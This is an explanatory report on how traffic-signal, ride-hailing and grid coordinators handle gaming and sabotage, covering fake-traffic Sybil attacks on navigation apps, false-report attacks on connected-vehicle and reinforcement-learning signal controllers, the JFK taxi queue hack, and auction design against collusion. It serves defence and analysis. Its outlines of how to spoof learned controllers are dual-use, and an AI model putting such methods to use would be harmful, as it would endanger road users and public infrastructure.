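# How AI Coordinators of Traffic, Power and Rides Can Handle Gaming and Sabotage

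## What a central coordinator does and how people work against it

A central coordinator is software that gathers data from many people and sets their routes, prices, tasks or shares of a common resource. Examples include adaptive traffic lights, ride-hailing dispatch systems, and the software grid operators use to decide how much each power plant should produce. A coordinator can often do better than people acting alone because it has data about all of them, but it also depends on them. Drivers can refuse trips, plant owners can misstate what their plants can produce, and anyone with a phone can send a navigation service a false location. How well a coordinator serves the public depends partly on how it handles this behavior.

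### The coordination loop

Most coordinators repeat five steps: sense the state of the system, predict what comes next, optimize an allocation, send out instructions or prices, and observe the response, which becomes input for the next round.

Traffic signals differ in how much of this loop they run. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into three kinds. Fixed-time signals follow plans that engineers prepare from historical counts. Actuated signals lengthen or cut a green phase when a detector registers vehicles. Adaptive signals keep adjusting their timing to observed or predicted traffic. SCOOT (Split Cycle Offset Optimization Technique), a widely used adaptive system, predicts changes in flow from roadside sensors. According to the survey *Green Wave as an Integral Part for the Optimization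 of Traffic Efficiency* (2025), SCOOT runs neighbouring junctions on a common cycle and optimizes the cycle's length, its green phases and the offsets, which are the lags between one junction's green and the next. The lights are the instructions to drivers, and the sensors then detect how traffic responds.

*GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi, describes how the industry usually dispatches rides in batches. At fixed intervals, the platform pools the open orders and idle drivers and discards pairs that are too far apart. For each remaining pair, models estimate the chance that the driver will answer, that the passenger will cancel and that the driver will cancel. A hand-written formula combines these estimates into one weight per pair. The Kuhn–Munkres algorithm, a classical matching method, then finds the one-to-one assignment with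 the highest total weight.

An invented example shows why this beats first come, first served, and why drivers might still work against it. Suppose Ana's trip has a weight of 10 with driver 1 and 9 with driver 2, while Ben's has 8 with driver 1 and 2 with driver 2. If Ana asks first and gets driver 1, Ben is left with driver 2, for a total of 12. The algorithm sends driver 2 to Ana and driver 1 to Ben, for a total of 17. But if the weights track what drivers earn, driver 1 gets a trip worth 8 instead of 10, and may be tempted to reject Ben and wait for a rider like Ana.

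Power grids run the loop at several speeds. *Resource Performance Expectations* (2026), a California Independent System Operator (CAISO) training course for plant and battery operators, describes the process for the state's grid and wholesale market, which CAISO manages. Owners submit bids, and their equipment transmits live measurements. A day ahead, one program chooses which plants to start so as to minimize total cost within the network's limits. In real time, a second program, security-constrained economic dispatch, recalculates output targets every five minutes. Units that provide regulation, the constant fine adjustment of supply to demand, normally receive a new target every four seconds.

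Texas uses a similar process. ERCOT's *Real Time Market Operations* (2025), from the state's main grid operator, describes how the five-minute calculation uses transmission limits and each plant's capabilities to set output targets and prices. The companies that represent the plants send in each plant's upper and lower limits every few seconds, so the optimizer relies on numbers from parties with a stake in the result.

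### Learned models and conventional optimization

As of late 2026, these systems use machine learning for much of their forecasting but still use conventional optimization for most of their allocation. Ride-hailing has gone furthest in using machine learning for allocation as well.

Older methods dominate at traffic junctions. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) describes most adaptive systems as heuristic optimization with linear control logic. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a reward, has done well in simulation. Kwesiga and colleagues trained such a controller on a hypothetical four-way junction, where it cut average delay by 11–32% across movements compared with well-tuned actuated signals. A controller trained on only one pattern of demand did worse when demand changed substantially.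 Training on varied patterns fixed this. The experiments assumed accurate vehicle counts, so they don't show how the controller would perform if someone falsified the counts.

Cities use learned models to advise engineers. Google's Project Green Light uses Google Maps driving trends to model traffic and recommends changes to existing signal plans, which city engineers can put in place. Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025) reports that the project covered 114 intersections in Boston and 18 cities in all. Vancouver began a pilot on July 17, 2026, that will run until the end of 2027, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program*.

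Ride-dispatch systems first used machine learning to inform the matching algorithm. An earlier DiDi system, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes, used reinforcement learning to estimate the long-run value of each assignment, and a matching solver then chose the assignments. GenMatch replaces the whole pipeline with one neural network, which reads the entire batch and picks order–driver pairs one at a time, excluding any pair that conflicts with an earlier pick. In 14-day live tests in three cities, Liu and colleagues found that GenMatch raised the share of completed trips by 3.86% and cut average pickup time by 1.84% compared with the older pipeline. The older engine remains as a fallback for when GenMatch's output is late or malformed.

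Grid operators have been more cautious. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) reports machine-learning forecasts of how much charge the state's batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw, but lists real-time optimization only as a potential use. Tests give a good technical reason for caution. In *When Does Learned Constraint Selection Pay in Security-Constrained Optimisation?* (2026), a neural network that chose which plants to run on a test grid produced unworkable schedules 95% of the time. Adding a repair step and a conventional linear program produced a workable schedule on every test day, at a cost within 2.9% of the full optimization and 161 times faster. On a larger grid, the network alone failed on all 30 test days, while the combined method never failed.

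Utilities and grid operators are also using learned models for more of the work around dispatch. Utilities already use deep learning for jobs including load forecasting and demand response (paying customers to consume less when supply is tight), according to the trade publication Utility Dive (2026). It also reports that a New York audit in September warned of "growing dependency". At CAISO, AI agents check more than 500 next-day requests for plant outages each night in under eight minutes, according to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* by Khuhro, an executive of the company that built the agents. Human reviewers keep the final authority.

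Whether a coordinator uses a linear program or a neural network matters less than one might expect to someone who wants to game it. A false reading misleads one as easily as the other, and a driver can ignore instructions from either. Learning does add one vulnerability, because people's past behaviour shapes what the system does later. GenMatch trains on trips that drivers accepted and completed, so if many drivers refuse a certain kind of trip, their refusals affect later assignments too.

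### Why people defect: the basic terms

Compliance means doing what the coordinator asks, or reporting to it truthfully. A defector is a person who departs from the behaviour the coordinator relies on, whether for gain, in protest or to do harm. The term does not imply wrongdoing here, since a driver who turns down a dangerous pickup is also a defector.

In economics, a mechanism is a rule that turns people's reports or actions into allocations and payments. It is incentive compatible when each person does best by reporting honestly or following instructions. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example, a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins a single item. If the winner pays a price that the seller fixed beforehand, bidders have reason to exaggerate what the item is worth to them. If the winner pays the winning bid, they have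 reason to understate it. If the winner pays the second-highest bid, they do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. Only the last of these payment rules is incentive compatible.

An equilibrium is a state in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour, but it can still be bad for everyone. For example, a grid operator might ask a hundred households to delay charging their cars on an evening when power is short. One more car makes no noticeable difference to the grid, so each household is better off charging now, whatever the others do. But if they all charge now, the power fails and everyone is worse off than if they had all waited. A situation like this, in which each person's interest conflicts with the group's, is called a social dilemma.

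There is more hope when a dilemma repeats. Tacchetti and colleagues note that when the same people meet repeatedly with no known end, there are often several equilibria. In a shared fishery, for example, one equilibrium has everyone limiting their catch, and another has everyone overfishing until the stock collapses. A coordinator can then try to use its prices, penalties and rules to steer people toward the better equilibrium.

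### Motives and channels

People's motives determine which remedies can work. People who defect for gain are gaming the system. They exploit the coordinator's rules or data for their own benefit, and a better payment rule may remove the profit. People who defect in protest want a different policy or different treatment. They may accept a loss to get it, so a modest change in price may not change their behavior. Saboteurs want to damage or disrupt the system, even when this harms them too. Incentive compatibility applies to participants who care about what the mechanism gives them, so it provides little protection against a saboteur who doesn't.

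The channel is the means by which a defector acts, and it determines where a defence has to sit.

| Channel | What the defector does | Step of the loop it affects first | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| False data | Sends untrue measurements or reports | Sense | Phones that faked a traffic jam on a navigation map |
| Refusal | Ignores or declines an instruction | Instruct | A driver who rejects an assigned trip |
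| Withheld supply | Hides capacity that is really available | Sense, then price | Drivers who go offline at an airport until fares surge |
| False claims | Seeks payment or an excuse on false grounds | Observe | Stadium lights switched on before a grid emergency, to be paid for switching them off |
| Physical obstruction | Blocks or damages equipment | Any | A person who covers a sensor or stands in front of a vehicle |

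How people work against a coordinator doesn't depend on why they do it. Drivers who log off together may be trying to raise fares or may be on strike, and the platform's data look much the same in both cases.

Withheld supply shows how little a defector sometimes needs to do. In the ride-hailing model of Wang and Fielbaum (2026), in *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, a trip of length ℓ costs p(1 + g)ℓ, where p is the base rate and g measures the shortage of drivers in the zone where the trip starts:

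g = max(0, requests − idle drivers − drivers on their way) ÷ requests

With 20 requests, 12 idle drivers and 3 more arriving, g is 5/20, and passengers pay 1.25 times the base fare. If five of the idle drivers switch off their apps, g rises to 10/20 and the fare to 1.5 times the base, even though they are still parked nearby. No one has to send a false report, because the platform counts only drivers whose apps are on. This example is only arithmetic on Wang and Fielbaum's formula, since their simulated drivers cannot go offline.

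Much of the technical literature leaves out such behaviour. Wang and Fielbaum observe that almost all research on repositioning (sending idle drivers to where passengers will need them) assumes that drivers comply.

### Honest error and inability to comply

Many departures from a coordinator's plan happen without anyone working against it. ERCOT found that most pricing anomalies in its real-time market came from incorrect input data, and that some could go undetected for more than six months. Nothing in its account suggests fraud, but an analyst who saw only the price could not tell whether a wrong limit had been entered by mistake or dishonestly.

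Following a coordinator's instructions literally can also cause harm. Some power plants in California turn automatic control on and off according to a flag in the dispatch software. CAISO, the state's main grid operator, reports that instructions go out slightly early, so generators switch too soon and disturb the grid's frequency. It asks plant operators to keep a manual means of control and not to rely on the flag alone.

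A coordinator usually gives people a way to declare that they can't follow an instruction. CAISO requires plant owners to report an outage whenever a physical restriction limits a unit's output, and forbids them to report one for economic reasons. Wind and solar plants may generally produce whatever the weather allows until they receive an instruction to cut back, so a wind farm that falls short on a still day has broken no rule. An owner who finds today's price unattractive could falsely claim a broken pump. But these allowances are necessary, because an operator that stopped believing such claims would send instructions to machines that cannot follow them.

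### How to judge a response

A coordinator can respond to defection by changing its prices, checking its data, penalizing people or falling back on a safer mode. We can judge a response by four standards.

Total benefit is the most obvious criterion. It asks whether the response leaves people as a whole better off, after counting its own harms and expenses. The answer depends on which outcomes are measured. DiDi's tests track completed trips, pickup times and revenue. Tacchetti and colleagues discuss mechanisms that aim at equality, the group's total return or approval in a vote of the people affected. A rule that scores well on one of these may score badly on another.

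Safety works better as a limit than as one more goal to trade off against others. Signal controllers never give green to two conflicting streams of traffic, however much delay that might save. Grid operators also treat safety as a limit when markets fall short. Staff at CAISO, California's grid operator, can enter instructions by hand to prevent an emergency that normal market operations cannot address, and those instructions cannot set the market price. A response to gaming that makes such limits easier to breach is a bad one, even if it saves money.

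Defection can be unfair to those who comply. In Wang and Fielbaum's simulation of Manhattan, some drivers used an AI agent to maximize their own income while the rest obeyed the platform. When the platform sent drivers to cover requests it had just lost, the self-interested drivers gained mainly by taking fares from the obedient ones. When the platform planned from a forecast, they served additional passengers instead. Taking fares from obedient drivers is more worrying for a coordinator, because drivers who keep losing out have good reason to stop obeying.

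The last standard is the cost of false positives, honest people whom the system wrongly treats as defectors. A related safeguard already runs in production. Liu, Wan and Lu (2026), in *EXHOLD*, describe how DiDi in Brazil deliberately delays some driver–order pairs in the hope of a better match. The delay rule has to satisfy a constraint:

P(unnecessary delay | the trip would have been completed) ≤ α

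Here α is the share of good matches that the company is willing to delay by mistake. Writing this limit down makes the trade-off explicit and open to audit. But such a cap can mislead when cheaters are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 drivers cheat, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging only 2% of the honest drivers. It flags 90 cheaters and 198 honest drivers, so more than two-thirds of the flagged drivers are honest. That might be acceptable if a flag leads to a second look at the data, but it is clearly unacceptable if a flag closes the driver's account.

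## False data in navigation, traffic signals and dispatch queues

A coordinator can follow sound rules and still allocate badly if its data are false. People can send it false readings, which is the main danger for navigation apps and for traffic signals that use radio messages from cars. They can also break in and change the coordinator's own records, as two men did with the taxi queue at New York's John F. Kennedy airport (JFK).

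### False traffic jams

Google Maps estimates traffic partly from the movements of phones that run it. In *Google Maps Hacks*, the artist Simon Weckert (2020) describes turning a green street red on the map by pulling 99 second-hand smartphones along it in a handcart. The app could then reroute drivers. 9to5Google's *Google Maps ‘hack’ uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams* adds that Weckert did this in Berlin, that each phone had its own SIM card and ran navigation, and that he often had to walk the same street several times before a jam appeared. The street went back to normal on the map when a passing vehicle was also using Maps.

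Most of the evidence is Weckert's own account, but Google did not dispute it. A spokesperson confirmed that the company treats many devices in one place as a sign of a jam and joked that it hadn't "quite cracked traveling by wagon".

A crowd of slow phones is weak evidence of a jam, since a street demonstration looks much the same (Weckert got the idea from watching one). But no car can drive at normal speed through a real jam, which may be why the one passing car could outweigh 99 phones. This also suggests that false jams are easiest to create on quiet streets, where there are no other cars moving at normal speed.

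Researchers have created false traffic jams on Waze, a navigation app that Google owns, using Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many users to gain influence over a system. In *Exploiting Social Navigation*, Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues ran 15 simulated drivers on a university campus in Israel. The false jam changed Waze's recommended route and stayed on the map for about 20 minutes after the fake cars stopped. In *Ghost Riders*, Wang, Wang and colleagues found that a single fake car was enough to create a false jam on every empty road they tried, in six US states and British Columbia. They also ran 1,000 fake cars from one server and kept a false jam on a Texas highway for an hour. They worked at night, far from real users, and stopped if any came near.

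A map can also be wrong without an attack. Google Maps asks drivers to confirm hazards that other users have reported, and normally removes a report that nobody confirms. McNeal (2026) writes in *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away* that a glitch in October 2026 left old reports up for hours or even days.

### Why a better average is not enough

A natural first defence is to combine the reports so that a few false ones can't distort the result. Suppose 20 real cars on a street each report 50 km/h, and someone adds five fake reports of 4 km/h. The mean falls to about 41 km/h, but the median, the middle value when the reports are in order, stays at 50. Statisticians call the median robust because a minority of extreme values barely moves it.

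Waze seems to have used something between the two. By sending in fast and slow fake cars in different proportions, Wang and colleagues inferred this rule:

displayed speed = (majority's speed × size of majority + mean speed × size of minority) ÷ all cars

The table applies all three methods to the invented street.

| Fake reports of 4 km/h, against 20 real reports of 50 km/h | Mean | Median | Rule inferred for Waze |
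|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40.8 | 50 | 48.2 |
| 19 | 27.6 | 50 | 39.1 |
| 21 | 26.4 | 4 | 14.9 |
| 99 | 11.7 | 4 | 5.3 |

The median is unaffected by fake cars until they outnumber the real ones, and then it fails completely. With 99 fake cars, it does worse than the plain mean.

A better formula can't correct for fake reports if its only input is the list of speeds. Suppose the coordinator receives 99 reports of 4 km/h and 20 of 50 km/h. These could come from an open road with 99 fake cars or a real jam with 20 fake cars. Any rule that uses only the speeds, including a neural network, must get one of these cases wrong because the input is identical. The coordinator needs outside information, such as who sent each report or readings from a separate sensor.

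Robust averages can also miss a real jam when everyone is honest. If only the first five of 25 cars have reached the jam, the median will still show a clear road.

### Making identities expensive

If an attack works because fake users outnumber real ones, a coordinator can try to make each identity harder to obtain. Ben Sinai and colleagues favour having Waze work with mobile phone companies to verify a phone number when a user registers, and occasionally to compare the phone's reported position with the location of the mast that serves it. They consider this more secure than looking for robotic driving patterns, since a skilled attacker can imitate a human driver.

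Requiring a phone number is a weak barrier by itself. Waze introduced verification by text message, but Wang and colleagues got past it. They also judge email checks, CAPTCHAs and checks on a phone's serial number easy to defeat. Attackers can alter most of the data sent from a phone they control.

Their own proposal relies on something that software finds hard to fake, which is being physically near other people's phones. It works as follows:

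1. When two users appear to be close together, the server tells one phone to broadcast a random string over Wi-Fi.
2. The other phone sends back the string it received. In highway tests this worked 98% of the time when the cars were less than 80 metres apart, and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres.
3. The server records the encounter as a link between the two accounts. Over months the links form a graph of physical encounters.
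4. An algorithm starts from a few trusted points, such as hotel Wi-Fi networks, and follows short random paths along the links. Accounts that these paths seldom reach get a low trust score.

An attacker can link a thousand fake cars to one another freely, but can connect them to the rest of the graph only by carrying real phones around. As a result, few paths lead to the fake cars.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a synthetic network of 10,000 honest users and 1,000 fakes. When the attacker had one real phone, the algorithm ranked a random fake below a random honest user more than 98% of the time, even after the phone had made 50,000 encounters. The attacker needed about 500 real phones to make the ranking no better than chance.

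The result is encouraging, but it depends on the cutoff the operator chooses. In one test the researchers flagged the lowest-ranked 10% of accounts, or 1,100, so even a perfect ranking would have flagged 100 honest users along with the 1,000 fakes. Wang and colleagues suggest treating flagged accounts gently, by giving their reports less weight and limiting their searches for nearby users until they have made a trip and met someone.

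The graph would probably not have stopped Weckert, because his 99 phones were real and close to real passers-by. It does prevent someone from easily passing off one phone as a thousand. No identity check would stop a crowd of real customers from booking robotaxis they don't want, either, because those bookings are genuine.

### False reports at traffic signals

Some newer traffic signals use the position and speed that cars broadcast by radio. The best-studied example is I-SIG (Intelligent Traffic Signal System), which the US Department of Transportation sponsored. It uses conventional optimization to find the signal plan with the least total delay, and in road tests it cut delay by 26.6%.

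In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018) simulated how one car sending false data could affect I-SIG, a signal control system that uses data from connected vehicles. In the worst case, the attack raised total delay by 68.1%, leaving it 23.4% higher than it would have been without I-SIG. In a simulation of a real junction with measured traffic, the attack caused a jam during which 22% of vehicles took more than seven minutes to complete a half-minute trip.

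One car among a hundred or more should not matter this much, and Chen and colleagues traced the problem to a compromise in the design. Roadside computers were too slow for long-range planning, so the software planned only a short way ahead and put serving every reported vehicle before reducing delay. As a result, one late arrival could shape the whole plan. Faster computers would help, but a second weakness would remain for decades. Until about 95% of cars have radios, I-SIG has to use the cars with radios to estimate where the others are, so one false report can distort its estimate of many vehicles.

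These attacks used detailed knowledge of the software. In *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks*, Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020) simulated an attacker who could only watch the signals and the radio messages. Total delay still rose by 19% with one fake vehicle at a time and by 23% with up to ten. Digital certificates did not help in either study, because they prove that a message came from a registered device, but the device's owner can still lie about where the car is.

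Learned controllers have the same weakness. In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a controller on a simulated copy of a junction in Cologne, and exaggerated the queue on one of its four approaches. The average wait rose from 5.3 seconds to 15.4 with ten fake cars per lane, and to 27.2 with twenty. Crude exaggeration did as much damage as an attack that used the controller's internal workings, so keeping the model secret would have given little protection. Five separately trained controllers also all performed worse under attack.

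Ten fake cars per lane cut the average wait on the attacker's own approach from 2.2 seconds to 1.7, but raised it on the other three approaches from 3.2 seconds to 14.8. Few people would go to this trouble to save half a second, so false reports at a junction like this one are more useful to a saboteur than to an impatient driver.

A city considering a return to fixed timing because of such attacks would have to run the same comparison with its own well-tuned plan. In this simulation, the learned controller kept the average wait below the fixed plan's 38.9 seconds even with twenty fake cars per lane. But its sevenfold advantage in normal conditions suggests that the fixed plan was weak, and I-SIG did worse under attack than the system it replaced.

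The rule against conflicting greens still holds during such an attack. Huang and colleagues note that separate hardware in the signal cabinet enforces it, along with the limits on green times. The harm at the junction is therefore mainly delay.

Cars that react to each other's messages don't all have such a backstop, and an error can spread among them. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) describes a simulation in which one car responded to false acceleration reports, and a second car then responded to the first one's accurate messages about its new movement. The simulation covered a single traffic scenario, but it shows that tracing a disturbance to its source is hard because the second car may receive only true messages about it.

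### Checking reports against the road

*Detection of malicious data in vehicular ad-hoc networks for traffic signal control* (Płaczek and Bernas, 2016) describes a detector that relies on real cars obeying physical limits and being visible to other cars. Each car has a trust score, which falls if the car seems to pass through another car in its lane, cross on red, stop on green or move at an unlikely speed. The score also falls if the sensors of a nearby trusted car detect nothing at the car's reported position. The signals ignore any car whose score drops to zero.

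In a simulated grid of 16 junctions, the full set of rules caught 90% of the false data and accepted 96% of the true data. Delay stayed within 1% of its level without an attack. Sightings by neighbours were also accurate on their own, while the rules about lane order and red lights had almost no effect alone. But the fake cars were easy to detect because they appeared at random places and moved at constant speeds. The rules could also hurt honest drivers, since a car that breaks down at a green light loses trust just when its data is most important for controlling the signals.

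Cities can also install sensors that drivers don't control. Chen and colleagues recommend using them to check what cars report. This is the most direct answer to the fake majority, because a detector in the road counts physical vehicles, so fake accounts don't add to its count. The sensors cost public money, and someone could tamper with them.

For navigation apps, Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2026), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing*, trained a detector against a simulated attacker that kept changing its methods to avoid detection. The detector tries to minimize

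total travel time + C × number of false alarms

where C is the cost of one false alarm. This gives it a reason to ignore unusual traffic with an innocent cause, such as a crash or a concert. Against the worst attack they could find, the detector reduced the deviation from normal travel time by 35% and 24% on two artificial road networks and by 38% on a model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota. (The paper's conclusion words this differently, as limiting the deviation to 34%.) It also beat the best alternative detector on all three, by between 4% and 34%.

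The simulation assumes that a correct alarm ends the attack at once. A real app would have to stop using data from suspect phones and fall back on historical averages and trusted sensors. That keeps false jams off the map, but historical averages won't show a new crash.

### The taxi queue at JFK

Taxi drivers at JFK wait in a holding lot, often for several hours, until a computer sends them to a terminal in roughly the order they arrived, a simple rule that most people would call fair. Daniel Abayev and Peter Leyman changed the queue records without changing the rule.

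*Queens Men Sentenced To Prison For Conspiring To Hack The Taxi Dispatch*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes how two men, Abayev and Leyman, and their partners gained access to a taxi dispatch system at various times between November 2019 and November 2020. They moved chosen taxis to the front of the queue and charged the drivers $10 each time. The scheme sped up as many as 1,000 trips a day. Both men pleaded guilty in October 2023. Abayev received four years in prison and Leyman two, and the judge ordered each to forfeit about $162,000 and pay about $3.5 million in restitution. Two Russian nationals whom prosecutors accuse of taking part were still at large in February 2024.

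Drivers were customers of the scheme as well as its victims, since each skip pushed back everyone still waiting honestly. According to the indictment, which the office summarized in *Two Men Arrested For Conspiring With Russian Nationals*, word spread among drivers, and some got free skips for recruiting others. Paying ten dollars to avoid hours of waiting is tempting, especially for a driver who sees others doing it.

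The obvious remedy is a second record that the same intruder can't change, such as a separate log of when each taxi entered the lot. A taxi that reached a terminal without a matching wait would then stand out. The organizers seem to have worried about such physical traces, since the indictment quotes a message warning drivers not to hang around near the lot. Robust averaging would not help, because a queue has only one record of each arrival, and identity checks would not have helped, because the taxis and drivers were real.

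### What honest users pay

Researchers have measured how well these defences catch fakes much more carefully than how they burden everyone else, so many of the burdens described below are inferences from how each defence works.

| Defence | Privacy | Money | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number at registration (Ben Sinai and colleagues) | Links driving data to a phone account | One carrier charge per user | Users who decline count for less |
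| Location check through the phone network (Ben Sinai and colleagues) | Involves the carrier in checking a driver's position | Repeated carrier charges | Poor coverage may cause failures |
| Graph of encounters (Wang and colleagues) | The operator learns who was near whom | Little, since it uses existing phones | New users, and those who refuse Wi-Fi permission, count for less |
| Trust scores and neighbours' sightings (Płaczek and Bernas) | Cars report on other cars | Sensors in each car | The signals ignored 4% of true data |
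| Roadside sensors (Chen and colleagues) | Little, if they only count vehicles | Public spending on equipment | Every vehicle counts, with or without a radio |
| Alarm and fallback (Eghtesad and colleagues) | Little | Lost time after a false alarm | Everyone temporarily loses some live data |

Roadside sensors seem best suited to busy junctions, where one installation protects thousands of drivers a day and nobody has to prove who they are. They are too expensive for every street on a navigation map, so apps will probably have to rely on some kind of identity check. Giving less weight to data from unverified users is much kinder than banning them, but where many drivers can't or won't pass the check, the map will be less accurate for everyone who drives there and easier for a few verified liars to mislead.

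## Making honest reports pay: mechanism design and its limits

A coordinator can use roadside sensors to check where a car is, but it has to rely on drivers to report how badly they need to charge their cars tonight. The best it can do is choose rules that make it in people's interest to report honestly. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies such rules. The same problem arises when a platform prices rides that drivers can refuse, or when a utility asks customers how much power they would have used.

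### The revelation principle

Suppose a car park has two charging slots and three drivers who each want one tonight. A slot is worth $10 to Dana, $7 to Eli and $4 to Fay. Giving the slots to Dana and Eli would produce the most value, $17 in total, but the operator doesn't know these figures.

If the operator takes sealed bids and charges each winner their own bid, bidders gain by understating what winning is worth to them. Dana and Eli can both understate their values and still win by bidding just enough to beat Fay.

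Under the revelation principle, an honest mechanism can match any result that people reach by strategic lying. The proof adds software to an existing auction. The software collects each driver's reported value, works out the bid a driver with that value would have made, and submits it. Lying to the software would only make it bid badly for the driver, so honesty is an equilibrium, with the same winners and payments as before.

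This simplifies the search for a good mechanism, because a designer can ignore every mechanism in which people misreport. It doesn't guarantee that a good mechanism exists. Whoever writes the software in the proof also has to know how people would have bid, which depends on what they believe about one another.

### The VCG payment

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which takes its name from three economists, needs no such knowledge. The software picks the allocation with the highest total reported value, then charges each person the loss that their presence causes others:

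payment by i = (highest total value the others could get without i) − (total value the others get with i there)

If Dana were absent, Eli and Fay would both charge, for a total value of $7 + $4 = $11. When Dana is present, the others get only Eli's $7, so she pays $11 − $7 = $4. By the same calculation, Eli pays ($10 + $4) − $10 = $4. Fay pays nothing because her presence doesn't change what the others get. Dana comes out $6 ahead and Eli $3.

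No driver acting alone can gain by lying. If Eli bid $5, he would still pay $4. If he bid $3, he would lose a slot that would have left him $3 ahead. Fay could win by bidding $8, but she would displace Eli and pay $7 for a slot worth $4 to her.

The economists Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, give the general proof. Subtracting the payment from i's own value gives:

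payoff of i = (i's true value + the others' reported value) − (a term that depends only on the others' reports)

i's report cannot change the last term. The software maximizes total reported value, which equals the first bracket when i is honest. This holds whatever the others report, so nobody has to guess what their rivals will do.

Ausubel and Milgrom also show that, under weak assumptions, VCG is the only mechanism that makes honesty best in this strong sense, always picks the most valuable allocation and takes no money from losers. A designer who wants to avoid VCG's flaws must therefore give up at least one of these properties. Many apparently do, since Ausubel and Milgrom describe practical applications of VCG as "rare at best".

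### Collusion and spite

The proof assumes each driver acts alone and cares only about their own slot and payment. The table shows what happens when Fay breaks either assumption.

| | Bids by Dana, Eli and Fay | Who charges | Each winner pays | Operator collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 10, 7, 4 | Dana and Eli | $4 | $8 |
| Fay colludes with Eli | 10, 7, 0 | Dana and Eli | $0 | $0 |
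| Fay bids out of spite | 10, 7, 6.9 | Dana and Eli | $6.90 | $13.80 |

Eli could collude with Fay by offering her $2 to bid nothing. She would have lost anyway, so she gains $2. Eli saves $4 and keeps $2 after paying Fay. Dana also saves $4, without knowing about the deal. The right cars still charge, but the operator loses its revenue. It also loses useful information about demand, because its records now show only two serious bids for two slots and no need for a third charger. *Bidder collusion* (2006) describes collusion as probably the most serious practical threat to auction revenue.

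A bidder can also act alone to raise what others pay, out of spite. By bidding 6.9, Fay makes each winner pay $2.90 more. She still loses and pays nothing, so she is exactly as well off as if she had bid 4, and VCG gives her no incentive either way. The bid is risky, though, because if the slot had been worth only $6 to Eli, Fay would have won it and paid $6. Spite is therefore safest for someone who knows the other bids, which is a good reason to keep past bids secret. The operator knows all the bids and could collect an extra $5.80 by inserting a fake bid of 6.9.

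### False names

VCG is easier to manipulate when someone needs several things at once. Suppose an electric bus needs both slots, which are worth $20 to it as a pair and nothing separately, while two car owners each value one slot at $5. The bus should win, but if each car owner bids $20, their bids total $40 and the software gives them the slots. The best total reported value for everyone other than the first owner is $20 whether or not that owner takes part, so the first owner pays nothing. The same is true of the second.

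Ausubel and Milgrom give this example with radio licences worth billions of dollars. The two owners have to trust each other, because if only one bids $20, that owner pays $15 for a $5 slot. One person who owns both cars and registers under two names doesn't face this risk, so the trick suits a Sybil attack. *Prrr* (2025), a paper on rewards for blockchain reporting, points out that a collusion-proof mechanism is also proof against false names. If fake identities could profit together, real people could profit by following the same plan.

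Losing bidders can't profit in this way, either by using false names or by colluding, if every bidder treats the items as substitutes. Roughly, this means that a higher price for one item never makes a bidder want less of another. Dana, Eli and Fay meet this condition because each wants just one slot, although Eli can still pay Fay to bid low. A car that needs three consecutive hours of charging doesn't meet it, and neither does a driver who needs every road along a route.

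### What happens to the money

Suppose the three drivers own the chargers together and want to share the $8. An equal refund gives each of them $2.67. But now Fay can gain by bidding $6.90, which raises the total to $13.80 and her refund to $4.60. To keep everyone honest, each person's refund must not depend on their own bid. The owners could give each driver a third of what the auction would have raised without that driver. With three drivers and two slots, that refund is zero, since any two of them could charge without competing. Tacchetti and colleagues describe neural networks that learn more elaborate refund rules, which return as much money as possible without weakening the incentive to be honest.

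VCG can also raise far too little revenue. If a slot really were worth $20 to each car owner in the bus example, both would win by bidding honestly and pay nothing, even though the bus company had offered $20. Ausubel and Milgrom think this weakness rules out VCG in most practical settings.

In a market with sellers as well as buyers, VCG can lose money. Suppose a car owner would sell stored power for $3 or more to a neighbour who values it at $8. VCG charges the buyer $3, the seller's cost, and pays the seller $8, the buyer's value. The operator has to cover the $5 difference. Vickrey noticed this problem, and Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite later proved that, in general, when both sides' values are private, no voluntary mechanism can guarantee every worthwhile trade without a subsidy.

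### Repeated auctions and imperfect optimizers

The proof covers only one auction, but drivers who use the same car park bid against each other every night. If the operator uses tonight's bids to set a minimum price for tomorrow, Dana has reason to hide how much she would pay. Repeated auctions also give colluders time to find each other. Tacchetti and colleagues report on simulated auctions in which the bidders were programs that learned by trial and error. Collusion emerged more often when winners paid their own bids than when they paid the second-highest bid. In auctions where winners paid their own bids, telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won increased competition.

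The proof also requires software that finds the best allocation exactly. Suppose the bus returns and bids 12 for both slots, against Dana's 10 and Eli's 7. The best choice is the two cars, for a total of 17, but software that uses a shortcut and serves the highest bid first gives both slots to the bus. If Dana bids 13 instead, the software serves her first and then Eli, because the bus no longer fits. Using the same shortcut, it calculates that the others would have had 12 without her and have 7 with her, so she pays $5 for a slot worth $10 to her and gains $5 by exaggerating.

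Dana's lie happens to improve the outcome, but it depends on guessing the bus's bid, which VCG was supposed to make unnecessary. If the bus had bid 30, outbidding it would have cost her $23.

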